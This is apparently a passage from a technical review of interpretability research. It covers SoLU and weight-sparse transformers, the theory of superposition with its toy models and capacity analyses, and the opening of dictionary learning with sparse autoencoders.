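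Elhage and colleagues concluded that a SoLU model probably has two tiers of features. Some have their own neurons and dominate whenever they are present. Others are spread across neurons and matter mainly when none of the first group is active. The second group may be even harder to study than it would be in a standard model, because someone who looks only at the SoLU activations could miss it altogether.

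They also took the result as moderate evidence for superposition. If a network gains by storing more features than it has neurons, discouraging polysemantic neurons should hurt its performance, and letting features share neurons again should restore it. The performance figures followed this pattern. If polysemantic neurons were an accident of training, discouraging them should have had little effect on performance.

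Other explanations fit as well. SoLU may have left the activations badly scaled, which is the problem the normalisation was meant to solve, and Elhage and colleagues still allowed that this could be part of the answer. Competition also restricts a layer whose neurons each have a single meaning, because two features that occur together weaken each other, as in the (4, 1, 4, 1) example. The weak, unrelated activations suggest that some features do not line up with neurons, which could happen even if there were no more features than neurons. The group tested superposition more directly in the formal account it published later in 2022.

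### Removing most of the connections

SoLU changes what neurons output but does not reduce their number of connections. A neuron in an ordinary MLP layer has a weight for every coordinate of the residual stream, so even a neuron with a clear meaning has thousands of connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers in which almost all weights are exactly zero.

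After every training step, they kept the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all weights in use and gradually reduced the number they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They also allowed at most a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero.

Sparse weights also affect the residual stream. Rotating the stream of an ordinary transformer doesn't change its output if the weights are rotated to match. In a sparse transformer, the same rotation would generally fill a row that had only a few nonzero weights with nonzero ones, breaking the limit on how many are allowed. Single coordinates of the stream, which Gao and colleagues call residual channels, should therefore carry meaning.

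The researchers trained their models, which typically had 8 layers and a 2,048-dimensional stream, on Python code. They wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, or about 86% probability for the right answer. A node was one neuron, one attention channel, or one point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel, and an edge was one nonzero weight. They froze every node outside the circuit at its average activation.

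The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one with nearly all weights nonzero) with the same training loss. Removing only the circuit for a task severely reduced performance on that task.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron becomes positive for either kind of opening quotation mark. Another becomes positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
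2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so it attends to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the second neuron's signal as its value, so it copies the type of mark to the position where the string must close.

A second circuit decides whether to close one bracket or two at the end of a list. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all tokens so far, and another detects whether the average is high enough for a nested list. This suggests that making a nested list longer could fool the model. If each open bracket counts as 1, a nested list with two open brackets among 20 tokens has the same average as a flat list with one among 10. When Gao and colleagues made nested lists longer, the model began to close them as if they were flat. Longer lists also fooled dense models of similar ability, which suggests that the circuit is not just a quirk of sparse training.

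These are favourable cases, since the researchers chose the three circuits for their apparent simplicity. They spent about a day on each. The main parts of the string circuit have 41 edges in total, and the task uses 9 of them. The bracket circuit runs through six channels with 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the simplified account leaves out components with another 1,217 edges. Some nodes had exactly one meaning across all the training data, but others did not. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over nodes that also served other purposes.

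### Doubts about the circuits

A small circuit may solve a task without being what the model normally uses. *Interpretability in the Wild* had found a version of this problem in a smaller circuit that looked faithful but was less complete. A post from a project in the Anthropic Fellows Program, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results of Gao and colleagues but presented evidence that the circuits do not match the model's true computations. Gao and colleagues' search could produce such circuits because it rewards any small set of nodes that performs the task when all other nodes are frozen at their average values. They acknowledged that this is a weak test, and that their circuits fail a stricter one in which irrelevant nodes take any value they have on ordinary text.

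Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single MLP weights without choosing tasks. They set one weight at a time to zero, found where in a text this changed the predictions most, and had a language model write short rules describing those places. They kept the best of 100 rules and tested it on new text.

The test was to remove the weight everywhere except where the rule held. If CE₀ is the loss of the intact model, CE_∅ the loss without the weight and CE_f the loss when the weight acts only where rule f holds, then

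recovery(f) = 1 − (CE_f − CE₀) / (CE_∅ − CE₀)

A good rule had to recover at least 75% of the damage and apply to no more than half of all positions. Its opposite could recover at most 25% of the damage.

About 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from one of Gao and colleagues' models reliably passed, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. But those two models were trained on very different text. In a fairer comparison, between a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture and training stories, 9.6% and 1.5% passed, respectively. Sparse training clearly helps, but most of a sparse model's nonzero weights still have no short description that works. Part of the gap may also come from testing individual weights, because a dense model spreads its computation over many more weights and each one matters less.

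### Choosing a few neurons for each token

Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, but the zeros in weight-sparse models are scattered. *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) uses a different form of sparsity, in which most neurons are inactive for any given token. It adapts mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, by shrinking each subnetwork to a single neuron.

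The layer has 16 parallel channels, each with its own pool of neurons. In each channel a gate scores the neurons and selects eight. If z is the layer's input, the channel computes

Σᵢ gᵢ · wᵢᵒᵘᵗ · (wᵢⁱⁿ · z)

over the selected neurons, where gᵢ is the gate's score for neuron i and the two w's are its input and output weights. The gate is cheap because it identifies each neuron by a pair of entries from two short lists. A channel with 10,000 neurons needs only two lists of 100 scores.

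Because the neurons have no activation function of their own, the layer is just a matrix multiplication once the gate's selection is fixed. This removes much of the difficulty that MLP layers posed for path expansion. As Schug points out, the layer splits into a part that selects a circuit and a part that applies it, much as an attention head splits into QK and OV circuits. Researchers would still have to explain the gate's selections, but at each token they would have to account for at most 128 active neurons per layer.

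Schug compared models of up to 4 billion parameters at four computing budgets, giving each architecture the same number of arithmetic operations, up to 6 × 10¹⁸. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was lower than with standard MLP layers at every budget. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, adding a ReLU nonlinearity to the neurons raised perplexity from 18.2 to 21.1. However, these budgets are very small by current standards, and models that use the same number of operations can take different amounts of time to train on existing hardware.

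The evidence on interpretability comes from a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. Schug compared the sets of neurons that the gate selected for different tokens. The set for "dog" resembled those for "bunny" and "kitten", and the set for the name "Max" resembled those for other names, but the set for "wore" had no close match with a related meaning. Schug also gave the model a prompt such as "The turtle was" and replaced its gate values with those from a prompt with a different noun. This moved the prediction moderately toward the other noun's adjective.

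These results show that groups of neurons are organised by meaning, but Schug did not test whether any single neuron has only one meaning. Earlier work by Herbst and colleagues gives some indirect support for that idea. According to Schug, they found that neurons in mixture-of-experts models tend to become less polysemantic as fewer experts are active.

### Whether the price is acceptable

Elhage and colleagues wanted interpretable designs to preserve a model's performance without adding much to its training cost, since companies that already spend millions of dollars on training are unlikely to pay millions more for clearer neurons. SoLU with normalisation meets the cost requirement, and so far Schug's layer does too, but neither has been shown to remove polysemantic neurons. Weight-sparse models come closest to removing them but are too expensive to replace commercial models, as Gao and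 colleagues acknowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still describes it as a challenge to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

This drawback may be acceptable for models built only for research. Gao and colleagues would like to train a series of sparse models up to the ability of GPT-3 and look for the same circuits in dense models. A team member wrote in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that they accept the downside of having to train a special model because it makes the circuits so clean.

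They have also tried to connect the two kinds of model by training a sparse model together with maps that translate its activations into those of a dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type and mapped that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second attempt, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

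These results don't prove that models with clear neurons must be inefficient. Part of the inefficiency of weight-sparse models comes from hardware and from training methods that leave many neurons permanently inactive. It is also unclear how much ordinary models need to change. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reports that unmodified MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as the features found by sparse autoencoders.

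## The theory of superposition, 2022

In 2020, Olah's group guessed that networks store more features than they have neurons, and the SoLU experiments later gave this idea some indirect support. Three months after those experiments, Elhage, Hume and colleagues stated the idea as a theory in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) and trained networks small enough to test it.

Suppose a layer with m dimensions represents each feature i by a direction Wᵢ, and let xᵢ be the strength of that feature in the current input. With n features, the layer's activation vector is

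h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ

A later layer can read feature i by taking the dot product of h with Wᵢ:

Wᵢ·h = xᵢ·‖Wᵢ‖² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ xⱼ·(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)

The first term is the feature. The rest is interference, the amount that other active features add to the reading. Perpendicular directions cause no interference, but m dimensions can contain only m mutually perpendicular directions. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so at least some features interfere.

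According to the hypothesis, training produces this arrangement because representing the extra features reduces the loss more than interference increases it. This depends on sparsity, meaning that each feature is rarely active. Two features are then seldom active at once, which limits interference, and a nonlinear function can filter out small errors. Elhage and colleagues described the result as a small network that noisily simulates a larger one, in which every feature would have its own neuron.

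"Toy Models of Superposition" describes the difficulty of defining a feature. If any function of the input counts, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat". If features must be understandable to people, the definition excludes properties that a network uses but nobody has recognised. The researchers preferred to define a feature as any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. Their experiments avoid the problem because they chose the features themselves.

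### Polysemantic neurons without superposition, and the reverse

Polysemanticity is the observation that a single neuron responds to unrelated things, and superposition is one possible explanation for it. The post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* criticizes researchers and grantmakers for often treating the two as the same.

A layer with two neurons can represent two features along the directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). Each neuron takes part in both features, so both neurons are polysemantic. But the layer has no superposition, because there are only two feature directions and they are perpendicular, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates them completely.

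Computation can also mix features. A small ReLU network can approximate the product of two numbers from the identity

x·y = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

The post describes a four-neuron network that learned roughly this method. Its neurons respond to x + y or x − y, so someone who varied one input at a time would call them polysemantic, even though the problem has only two dimensions.

Superposition can occur without polysemantic neurons in parts of a model that have no neurons. The residual stream, for example, has no privileged basis, but it could still hold more features than it has dimensions. In a layer with neurons, superposition makes some of them polysemantic because there are more features than neurons.

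### Older versions of the idea

Neuroscientists and early neural network researchers had long discussed distributed representations, in which many neurons together represent each thing. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the term covers two ideas. Suppose a network must represent sixteen objects that combine four shapes with four colours. The simplest code uses one neuron per object. A distributed code could instead split each object into independent features, with four neurons for shape and four for colour. Another could number the objects in binary and use only four neurons, which represents more items than there are neurons. Only the binary code resembles superposition, and it works well as long as the network never has to represent two objects at once.

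"Toy Models of Superposition" cites work by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues as the earliest known use of the term "superposition" for artificial networks. They studied word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in language systems, and suggested that the vector for a word with several senses is a superposition of the vectors for those senses. For example, the vector for "bank" would be a weighted sum of a vector for riverbanks and one for financial institutions. They later extended the idea to a large set of sparse components, which they called atoms of discourse.

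The other main source is compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics about recovering a long vector from a few measurements. Recovery is impossible in general but often possible if most of the vector's entries are zero.

### Room for nearly perpendicular directions

High-dimensional spaces contain far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones. If each of a vector's m coordinates is chosen at random as +1/√m or −1/√m, the vector has length 1. *Binary encoding as a simple explicit construction* explains that the dot product of two such vectors approximately follows a normal distribution around zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√m. In 1,000 dimensions, that is about 0.03, so most pairs are nearly perpendicular.

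A standard probability bound then limits the chance that a given pair has a dot product larger than ε to at most 2·exp(−mε²/2). Adding up this chance over all pairs shows that one can find n vectors with every dot product below ε whenever

n ≤ exp(mε²/4)

If ε is 0.2, this guarantees about 22,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions and about 485 million in 2,000. The number grows exponentially with dimension, but it depends heavily on how much overlap is acceptable. With ε at 0.1, the same formula guarantees only 12 vectors in 1,000 dimensions, even though 1,000 can be exactly perpendicular.

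Small overlaps between feature directions add up. When k other features are active at strength 1 in a space of m dimensions, the interference on a given feature is typically about √(k/m). In 1,000 dimensions, ten active features produce interference of about 0.1, but 250 produce about 0.5, which is hard to tell apart from a real signal. Nearly perpendicular directions therefore help only if few features are active at once.

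Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how many dimensions this takes. Classical compressed sensing needs a number of dimensions proportional to k·log(n/k) to recover n features of which at most k are active. But its usual algorithm searches through all the vectors that fit the measurements for the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which a single network layer can't do. If each feature must be readable with one dot product, Garg and colleagues proved that a number proportional to k²·log n is enough, and that it is impossible to do much better. The square arises because k overlaps can all point the same way. To keep their total below ε, each overlap must be below ε/k, and putting ε/k into the formula above gives

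m ≥ 4k²·ln(n)/ε²

Doubling the number of active features therefore requires about four times as many dimensions. Giving the readout a bias and an activation function, as a real neuron has, has little effect on this relationship.

Garg and colleagues also corrected the usual picture of the geometry by pointing out that a network may write a feature along one direction and read it along another. Suppose it writes "happy" along (1, 0) and "cat" along (0.5, 0.87), which are only 60 degrees apart. It can still read both perfectly, using (1, −0.58) for "happy" and (0, 1.15) for "cat", because each reading direction is perpendicular to the other feature's writing direction. With many features, each reading direction must be nearly perpendicular to the other features' writing directions, but the writing directions may be strongly correlated with each other.

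The exponential growth applies when the number of active features stays fixed. If each feature is active with a fixed probability, adding features also makes more of them active at once. Elhage and colleagues noted that the number of features can then grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions, although each dimension can accommodate more features as they become sparser.

### The toy model

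To find out whether training actually produces superposition, Elhage and colleagues generated artificial data. Each input is a vector x of n features. A feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions Wᵢ, and the network uses the same directions to write and to read. The vector x stands for the neurons of an imagined large network, and h for the smaller network that researchers can observe. Training minimises

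L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. After training, the matrix WᵀW shows what the network learned. An entry on the diagonal is close to 1 if the network represents that feature and 0 if it does not, and the entries off the diagonal are the interference.

In the basic experiment, the network had 5 dimensions in which to represent 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. As a control, the researchers trained the same network without ReLU, which made it linear. It used one dimension for each of the 5 most important features and did not represent the other 15, however sparse the features were. The network with ReLU did the same when every feature was always active.

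Once the features were sparse, the model began to represent some of the less important ones in antipodal pairs, in which two features share a dimension and point in opposite directions. At higher sparsity, more features shared dimensions, eventually including the most important ones. A larger version with 80 features in 20 dimensions produced a similar pattern.

The loss shows why ReLU makes the difference. For the linear network, it is roughly

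Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first sum falls when the network represents more features, and the second rises when their directions overlap. For a linear network, the second always outweighs the benefit of an extra feature. With ReLU, if a single feature is active at strength 1, the loss becomes

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ·ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

If Wⱼ·Wᵢ is negative, ReLU sets the interference to zero, so it adds no error. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive interference. The network still makes errors when several features are active together, but those inputs become rare as sparsity rises.

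### Two features in one dimension

A calculation by hand shows the trade-off. It is an illustration and not a result from the paper. Let two equally important features share one dimension, with weights +1 and −1 and no bias. Each is active with probability p, independently of the other, and then takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network stores

h = x₁ − x₂

and returns x′₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and x′₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right. If both are active, say at 0.8 and 0.3, the outputs are 0.5 and 0. Each is wrong by 0.3, the smaller of the two values.

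The squared error when both are active is therefore twice the square of the smaller value. On average, the square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 is 1/6, so the expected error is 1/3. Both features are active with probability p², which gives an expected loss of

p²/3

The alternative is to store only the first feature and always predict the mean of the second, which is p/2. The loss is then the variance of the second feature:

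p/3 − p²/4

Sharing gives a lower loss than keeping one feature if p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, that is, if p < 4/7. When each feature is active 10% of the time, the loss is 0.0033 with sharing and 0.031 with one feature kept, about nine times as much. At 90%, the loss is 0.27 with sharing and 0.098 with one feature kept.

Without ReLU, the outputs would be x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, so each feature would appear with a negative sign in the other's output. Even with the best biases, the loss would be twice that of keeping only one feature, at any value of p.

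The 4/7 is only the point where these two fixed arrangements have the same loss, and a trained network can use others. Tom McGrath of DeepMind, in a comment published with *Toy Models of Superposition*, solved the case of two features in one dimension exactly, leaving out the biases. He found an arrangement that the paper had missed, in which both weights are near 1/√2 and the network outputs roughly the average of the two features as its estimate of each. With the inputs used here, its loss is also p/3 − p²/4. This arrangement occurs when features are dense and both are important.

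### Sharp boundaries and regular shapes

Elhage and colleagues mapped the same two-feature case by varying the sparsity of both features and the importance of the second, from a tenth to ten times that of the first. For each combination, they trained ten networks, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. The networks either ignored the second feature, gave the dimension to it alone, or represented both features in it. The phase diagram shows these outcomes in separate regions with mostly sharp boundaries. The features share the dimension only when they are sparse, and most readily when they have similar importance.

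The researchers also calculated the loss for the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1) and coloured each point by whichever had the lowest loss, which produced a similar map. The boundaries are sharp because the best solution jumps from one set of weights to another where their losses cross. McGrath's exact solution showed that some transitions are smooth, which explains a blurred area in the experimental diagram.

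With many features of equal importance, the shapes became more elaborate. The researchers trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions and calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature received:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. A feature with its own dimension has D = 1, and each member of an antipodal pair has D = 1/2. The values clustered at a few fractions, each of which belongs to a regular arrangement.

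| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions used | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

These shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem in physics, the problem of how electrons that repel each other spread out on a sphere. A network splits its dimensions into separate groups, and features in different groups do not interfere with each other.

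The toy model gave features that tend to occur together perpendicular directions where possible, and often gave opposite directions to features that never occur together. If real networks do the same, this might explain some of the odd combinations in InceptionV1, since a cat's face and the front of a car rarely fill the same part of a photograph. But Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that the regular geometry was partly specific to the toy model, whose features, unlike real ones, are independent and equally important.

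Several outside researchers, including groups at Redwood Research and OpenAI, replicated the basic results before or soon after publication.

### Computing with shared neurons

Rebuilding an input only tests storage. A network might compress features to pass them on and unpack them whenever it has to compute something. To test this, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to return the absolute value of each feature, now drawn from −1 to 1:

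h = ReLU(W₁x), y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

The hidden layer now has neurons with a privileged basis, and the task requires them. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a clean solution uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative. With three features and six neurons, the network learned this solution.

They then gave the network 100 features and 40 neurons, enough to handle 20 features cleanly. When features were always active, each neuron represented a single feature. When each feature was active 10% of the time, a few neurons became slightly polysemantic. At 0.1%, every neuron was highly polysemantic, and the network still computed useful approximations of the absolute values.

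At intermediate sparsity, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Their strongest activations would look as if they came from a single feature and their weaker ones from a mix, as researchers had found in language models.

In one of these networks, two features shared a neuron unevenly. Suppose a neuron has input weights 2 and −½ for features A and B, and output weights ½ and 2. If A is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, and it adds 1 to the output for A, which is correct, but 4 to the output for B. If B is −1, the activation is ½, and it adds 1 to the output for B and only ¼ to the output for A. Sharing the neuron therefore distorts B's output much more than A's. A second neuron corrects this by strongly inhibiting B's output whenever A is positive, and ReLU sets any negative result to zero.

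The absolute value is a limited test because each output depends on only one feature, whereas most interesting computations combine several. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni proposed other models in 2024. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes these models as based on small logical operations that both MLP layers and attention heads can carry out.

### Dividing a limited capacity

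Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explained the sharp boundaries by asking how best to divide a limited number of dimensions among features. They defined a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension it receives, so the capacities add up to at most the number of dimensions. In the best solution, a small increase in capacity must reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature with partial capacity. Otherwise, moving capacity from one of these features to another would reduce the loss.

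If each additional unit of capacity given to a feature helps less than the last, the model does best to spread its capacity over many features. If each unit helps more than the last, the model should give each feature a full dimension or nothing, and there is no superposition.

They solved this exactly for a network that approximates Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i, with fewer neurons than features. The features have mean 0 and variance 1, and κ is their kurtosis. Apart from an overall constant that does not affect the result, the expected loss is

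(κ − 1)·Σᵢ(‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2·Σᵢ≠ⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Kurtosis multiplies only the first sum, which is the cost of representing features badly. At high kurtosis, interference therefore matters less in comparison. Features share dimensions only if κ is above 3, its value for a normal distribution, and their importance lies between

2λ/(κ − 1) and λ

where λ depends on the total capacity. Features above this range get their own dimension, and those below it get none.

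Sparsity raises kurtosis. If a feature is zero 90% of the time and otherwise follows a normal distribution around zero, its kurtosis κ is 30, and features share dimensions in the range from about 0.07λ to λ. The most important features have their own dimensions while less important ones share, which explains how a network can have both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. The exact boundaries vary with the activation function, so they don't transfer directly to a language model.

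The choice of loss also matters. In *Alternative Models of Superposition*, Roe and Goldstein changed the toy model's loss to count errors only on active features. The model could then represent dozens of features in two dimensions without any nonlinearity, because the loss no longer penalized false signals for inactive features. They spent about 30 hours on the work and said they were not confident in it, but it suggests that even the need for ReLU depends on what counts as an error.

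### Accidents of training

Polysemantic neurons may also form in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own. Lecomte and colleagues studied such networks. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), random starting weights can make one neuron respond to several features, and noise or a penalty that favours sparse activations can then preserve this overlap. The researchers derived this mechanism for simplified settings and observed it in trained models.

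Such accidents can be common. If each of 1,000 features were assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, about 500 pairs of features would share a neuron. Sparsity makes it harder for training to separate these pairs afterwards, because two rare features almost never occur together, so sharing a neuron hardly affects the loss.

If such accidents are the main cause, better training could remove polysemantic neurons without making a network worse. In a comment on *Toy Models of Superposition*, Jermyn, Hubinger and Schiefer reported that a network with enough neurons and a suitable starting point could learn a toy task with one feature per neuron, perhaps without loss of performance in some limits. The SoLU results suggest otherwise for language models. Accidents and a shortage of dimensions could also both produce polysemantic neurons in the same network.

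### Regions instead of directions

Both explanations assume that features are directions. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), Black and colleagues questioned this assumption. A network with ReLU neurons divides its activation space into many regions with flat boundaries, called polytopes. Within a polytope, the same neurons are on, and the network computes one linear function plus a constant. Crossing a boundary switches a neuron on or off and changes that function. Black and colleagues had also found that typical language-model neurons are polysemantic, and they proposed polytopes as units of analysis.

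If only direction matters, multiplying a whole activation vector by a constant should strengthen its features without changing what they are. When Black and colleagues did this in one layer of InceptionV1, some of the image labels changed, including one from cougar to fire screen and another from Shetland sheepdog to dishrag.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the idea that features are directions, but it does not rule out superposition. In the toy model, a bias of −0.2 hides interference of 0.1. Multiplying the activations by 3 raises the interference to 0.3, which passes the threshold, so an absent feature seems to appear. Scaling could therefore change labels even in a network whose features are all directions in superposition. Many methods also successfully find or alter information along a single direction, which suggests that directions capture a great deal. Curved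 and multidimensional features raise further doubts, which later research has examined more closely.

### Evidence from real models

Elhage and colleagues knew every feature in their toy model, so they could prove that superposition had occurred by counting the columns of W that were not close to zero and comparing that count with m, the number of hidden dimensions. No complete list of features exists for a language model. The toy model shows that ordinary training can produce superposition in a network with a ReLU when features are sparse and outnumber the dimensions. It can't show whether the features of real text meet those conditions, how many features a language model represents, or how much of its polysemanticity comes from superposition.

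*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* requires a demonstration of superposition in a real model to show that the feature directions are not perpendicular and that a stated method can recover the features. The stronger claim is that the model represents more features than it has dimensions, and recovering that many would establish it. Labelling neurons does not establish either claim. When GPT-4 wrote short explanations of 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, only 5,203 explained more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity. This result is consistent with superposition, but also with rotated features, accidents of training and neurons that have no clear meaning.

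In 2023, Wes Gurnee and colleagues applied sparse probing to several Pythia models. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property of the text from a model's activations, and a sparse probe uses only a few neurons. The researchers found that many neurons were polysemantic, but that small combinations of them could identify a concept cleanly. This fits the idea that each feature is spread over a few shared neurons, and it is hard to explain if the neurons are simply noisy. But a set of perpendicular features no larger than the number of neurons would give the same result if the features were rotated away from individual neurons. Sparse probing is therefore better evidence that features are directions than that a model has more features than neurons.

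Another approach is to derive the theory's large-scale consequences. The loss of language models falls smoothly as they grow, a pattern called a scaling law. Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025 that superposition could partly explain this. If a model of width m represents all its features along nearly perpendicular directions, the average squared overlap between directions is about 1/m, so the error from interference should fall in inverse proportion to the width.

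Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, tested when this holds, using the toy with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow networks the features split into two groups, even though all of them were alike. Some received a full-length direction and the rest almost none, and the loss fell only slowly with width. Above a critical width, the network represented every feature, and doubling the width roughly halved the loss. This width grows roughly as

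m* ∼ E·log(n/E)

where E is the average number of active features. The formula has the same form as the bound from classical compressed sensing and grows more slowly than the k² of Garg and colleagues. The two results measure different things, since Garg and colleagues required every feature to be readable for every sparse input, while the toy minimises the average error and can tolerate rare failures.

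Guo and colleagues also tried features that differ in frequency, as features of real text surely do. This raised the critical width, because common features took up more space, but it lowered the loss. All their experiments use the toy model, so they show which scaling law superposition would produce. Finding that a language model's loss fell with width at the same rate would be weak evidence for the theory, since other explanations could predict the same curve.

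*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) also questions how researchers measure polysemanticity. It examines individual MLP neurons and points out that inputs that seem to show several concepts may share a word form. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and about finance may simply detect the word. Metrics that count the two senses as separate concepts would then find superposition where there is a single feature. The "press" neuron that Geva and colleagues described may be an example. The problem does not affect neurons whose inputs have no words in common, but it means that researchers can't treat published rates of polysemanticity as measures of superposition.

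Elhage and colleagues wanted to solve superposition largely because they hoped to make claims about the safety of AI systems. Someone who could list all of a model's features might be able to show that it contains no circuit for a certain kind of harmful behaviour. They saw two main ways to get such a list, as well as mixtures of the two. One was to train models without superposition, which they expected would make the models perform worse. The other was to leave the model unchanged and search its activations for more directions than there are neurons. They estimated that a serious attempt at this on a large language model would mean decomposing a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens.

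## Dictionary learning, 2023

Researchers at Anthropic tried to train models without superposition, in some cases allowing only one neuron in a layer to fire at a time. This eliminated superposition in the layer, but the attempt failed because the neurons were still polysemantic, which the researchers had not expected.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) explain why training can favour a neuron with two meanings even when nothing is in superposition. In their example, the model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and every text contains exactly one of four equally common features, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾·ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses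 between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69.

The alternative was to leave the model alone and search its activations. If each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a large set, then finding the features means finding that set:

h ≈ b + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₙdₙ

Here h is an activation vector with m dimensions, b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a direction of length 1, and cᵢ is the strength of feature i, which is never negative. The set of directions is called the dictionary. It contains more directions than h has dimensions, but most strengths are zero for any given input. Neuroscientists and statisticians had worked on this problem since the 1990s under the names sparse coding and dictionary learning.

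### More directions than dimensions

The usual tools for finding structure in a set of vectors cannot solve this problem because they return at most m directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on, until no perpendicular direction is left after m steps. Rotating the axes only replaces them with m other axes. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose values are far from normally distributed, but its standard form has the same limit.

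Consider three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If the features are equally common and equally strong, and only one is active at a time, the activations vary by the same amount in every direction. PCA therefore can't single out one pair of axes, and no pair could separate all three features anyway.

A dictionary of three directions can separate the features, but two coordinates cannot determine three unknown strengths. Suppose only feature 2 is active, at strength 2, so that h = (−1, 1.73). The strengths (0, 2, 0) produce this vector, but so do (1, 3, 1) and (5, 7, 5), because the three directions add up to zero. The solution (0, 2, 0) stands out only because it is the sparsest, with just one nonzero strength.

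### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder learns the directions and a way of estimating the strengths together. It is a network with one hidden layer, and it takes in an activation vector and tries to return the same vector. Its encoder computes the strengths, and its decoder adds up the directions:

c = ReLU(W_enc·(h − b) + e)

ĥ = W_dec·c + b

The columns of W_dec are the directions dᵢ, and e is a vector of learned constants that act as thresholds. Training minimises

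L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α·Σᵢ cᵢ

averaged over many activation vectors. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, known as an L1 penalty, which charges for the total strength of the active features. The directions must keep a fixed length, since the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

In the example, suppose b and e are zero and the encoder uses the same three directions as the decoder. For h = (−1, 1.73), the dot products with the directions are −1, 2 and −1. ReLU turns them into (0, 2, 0), and the decoder returns exactly h. If α is 0.2, the penalty is 0.4. The strengths (1, 3, 1) would reconstruct h just as well, but their penalty would be 1.0.

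The penalty also pushes feature strengths below their true values. A threshold of −0.1 lowers the strength of feature 2 from 2 to 1.9. This adds a reconstruction error of 0.01 but reduces the penalty from 0.40 to 0.38, so the total loss falls from 0.40 to 0.39. In general, the strength that minimizes the loss for a lone feature is α/2 below the true one.

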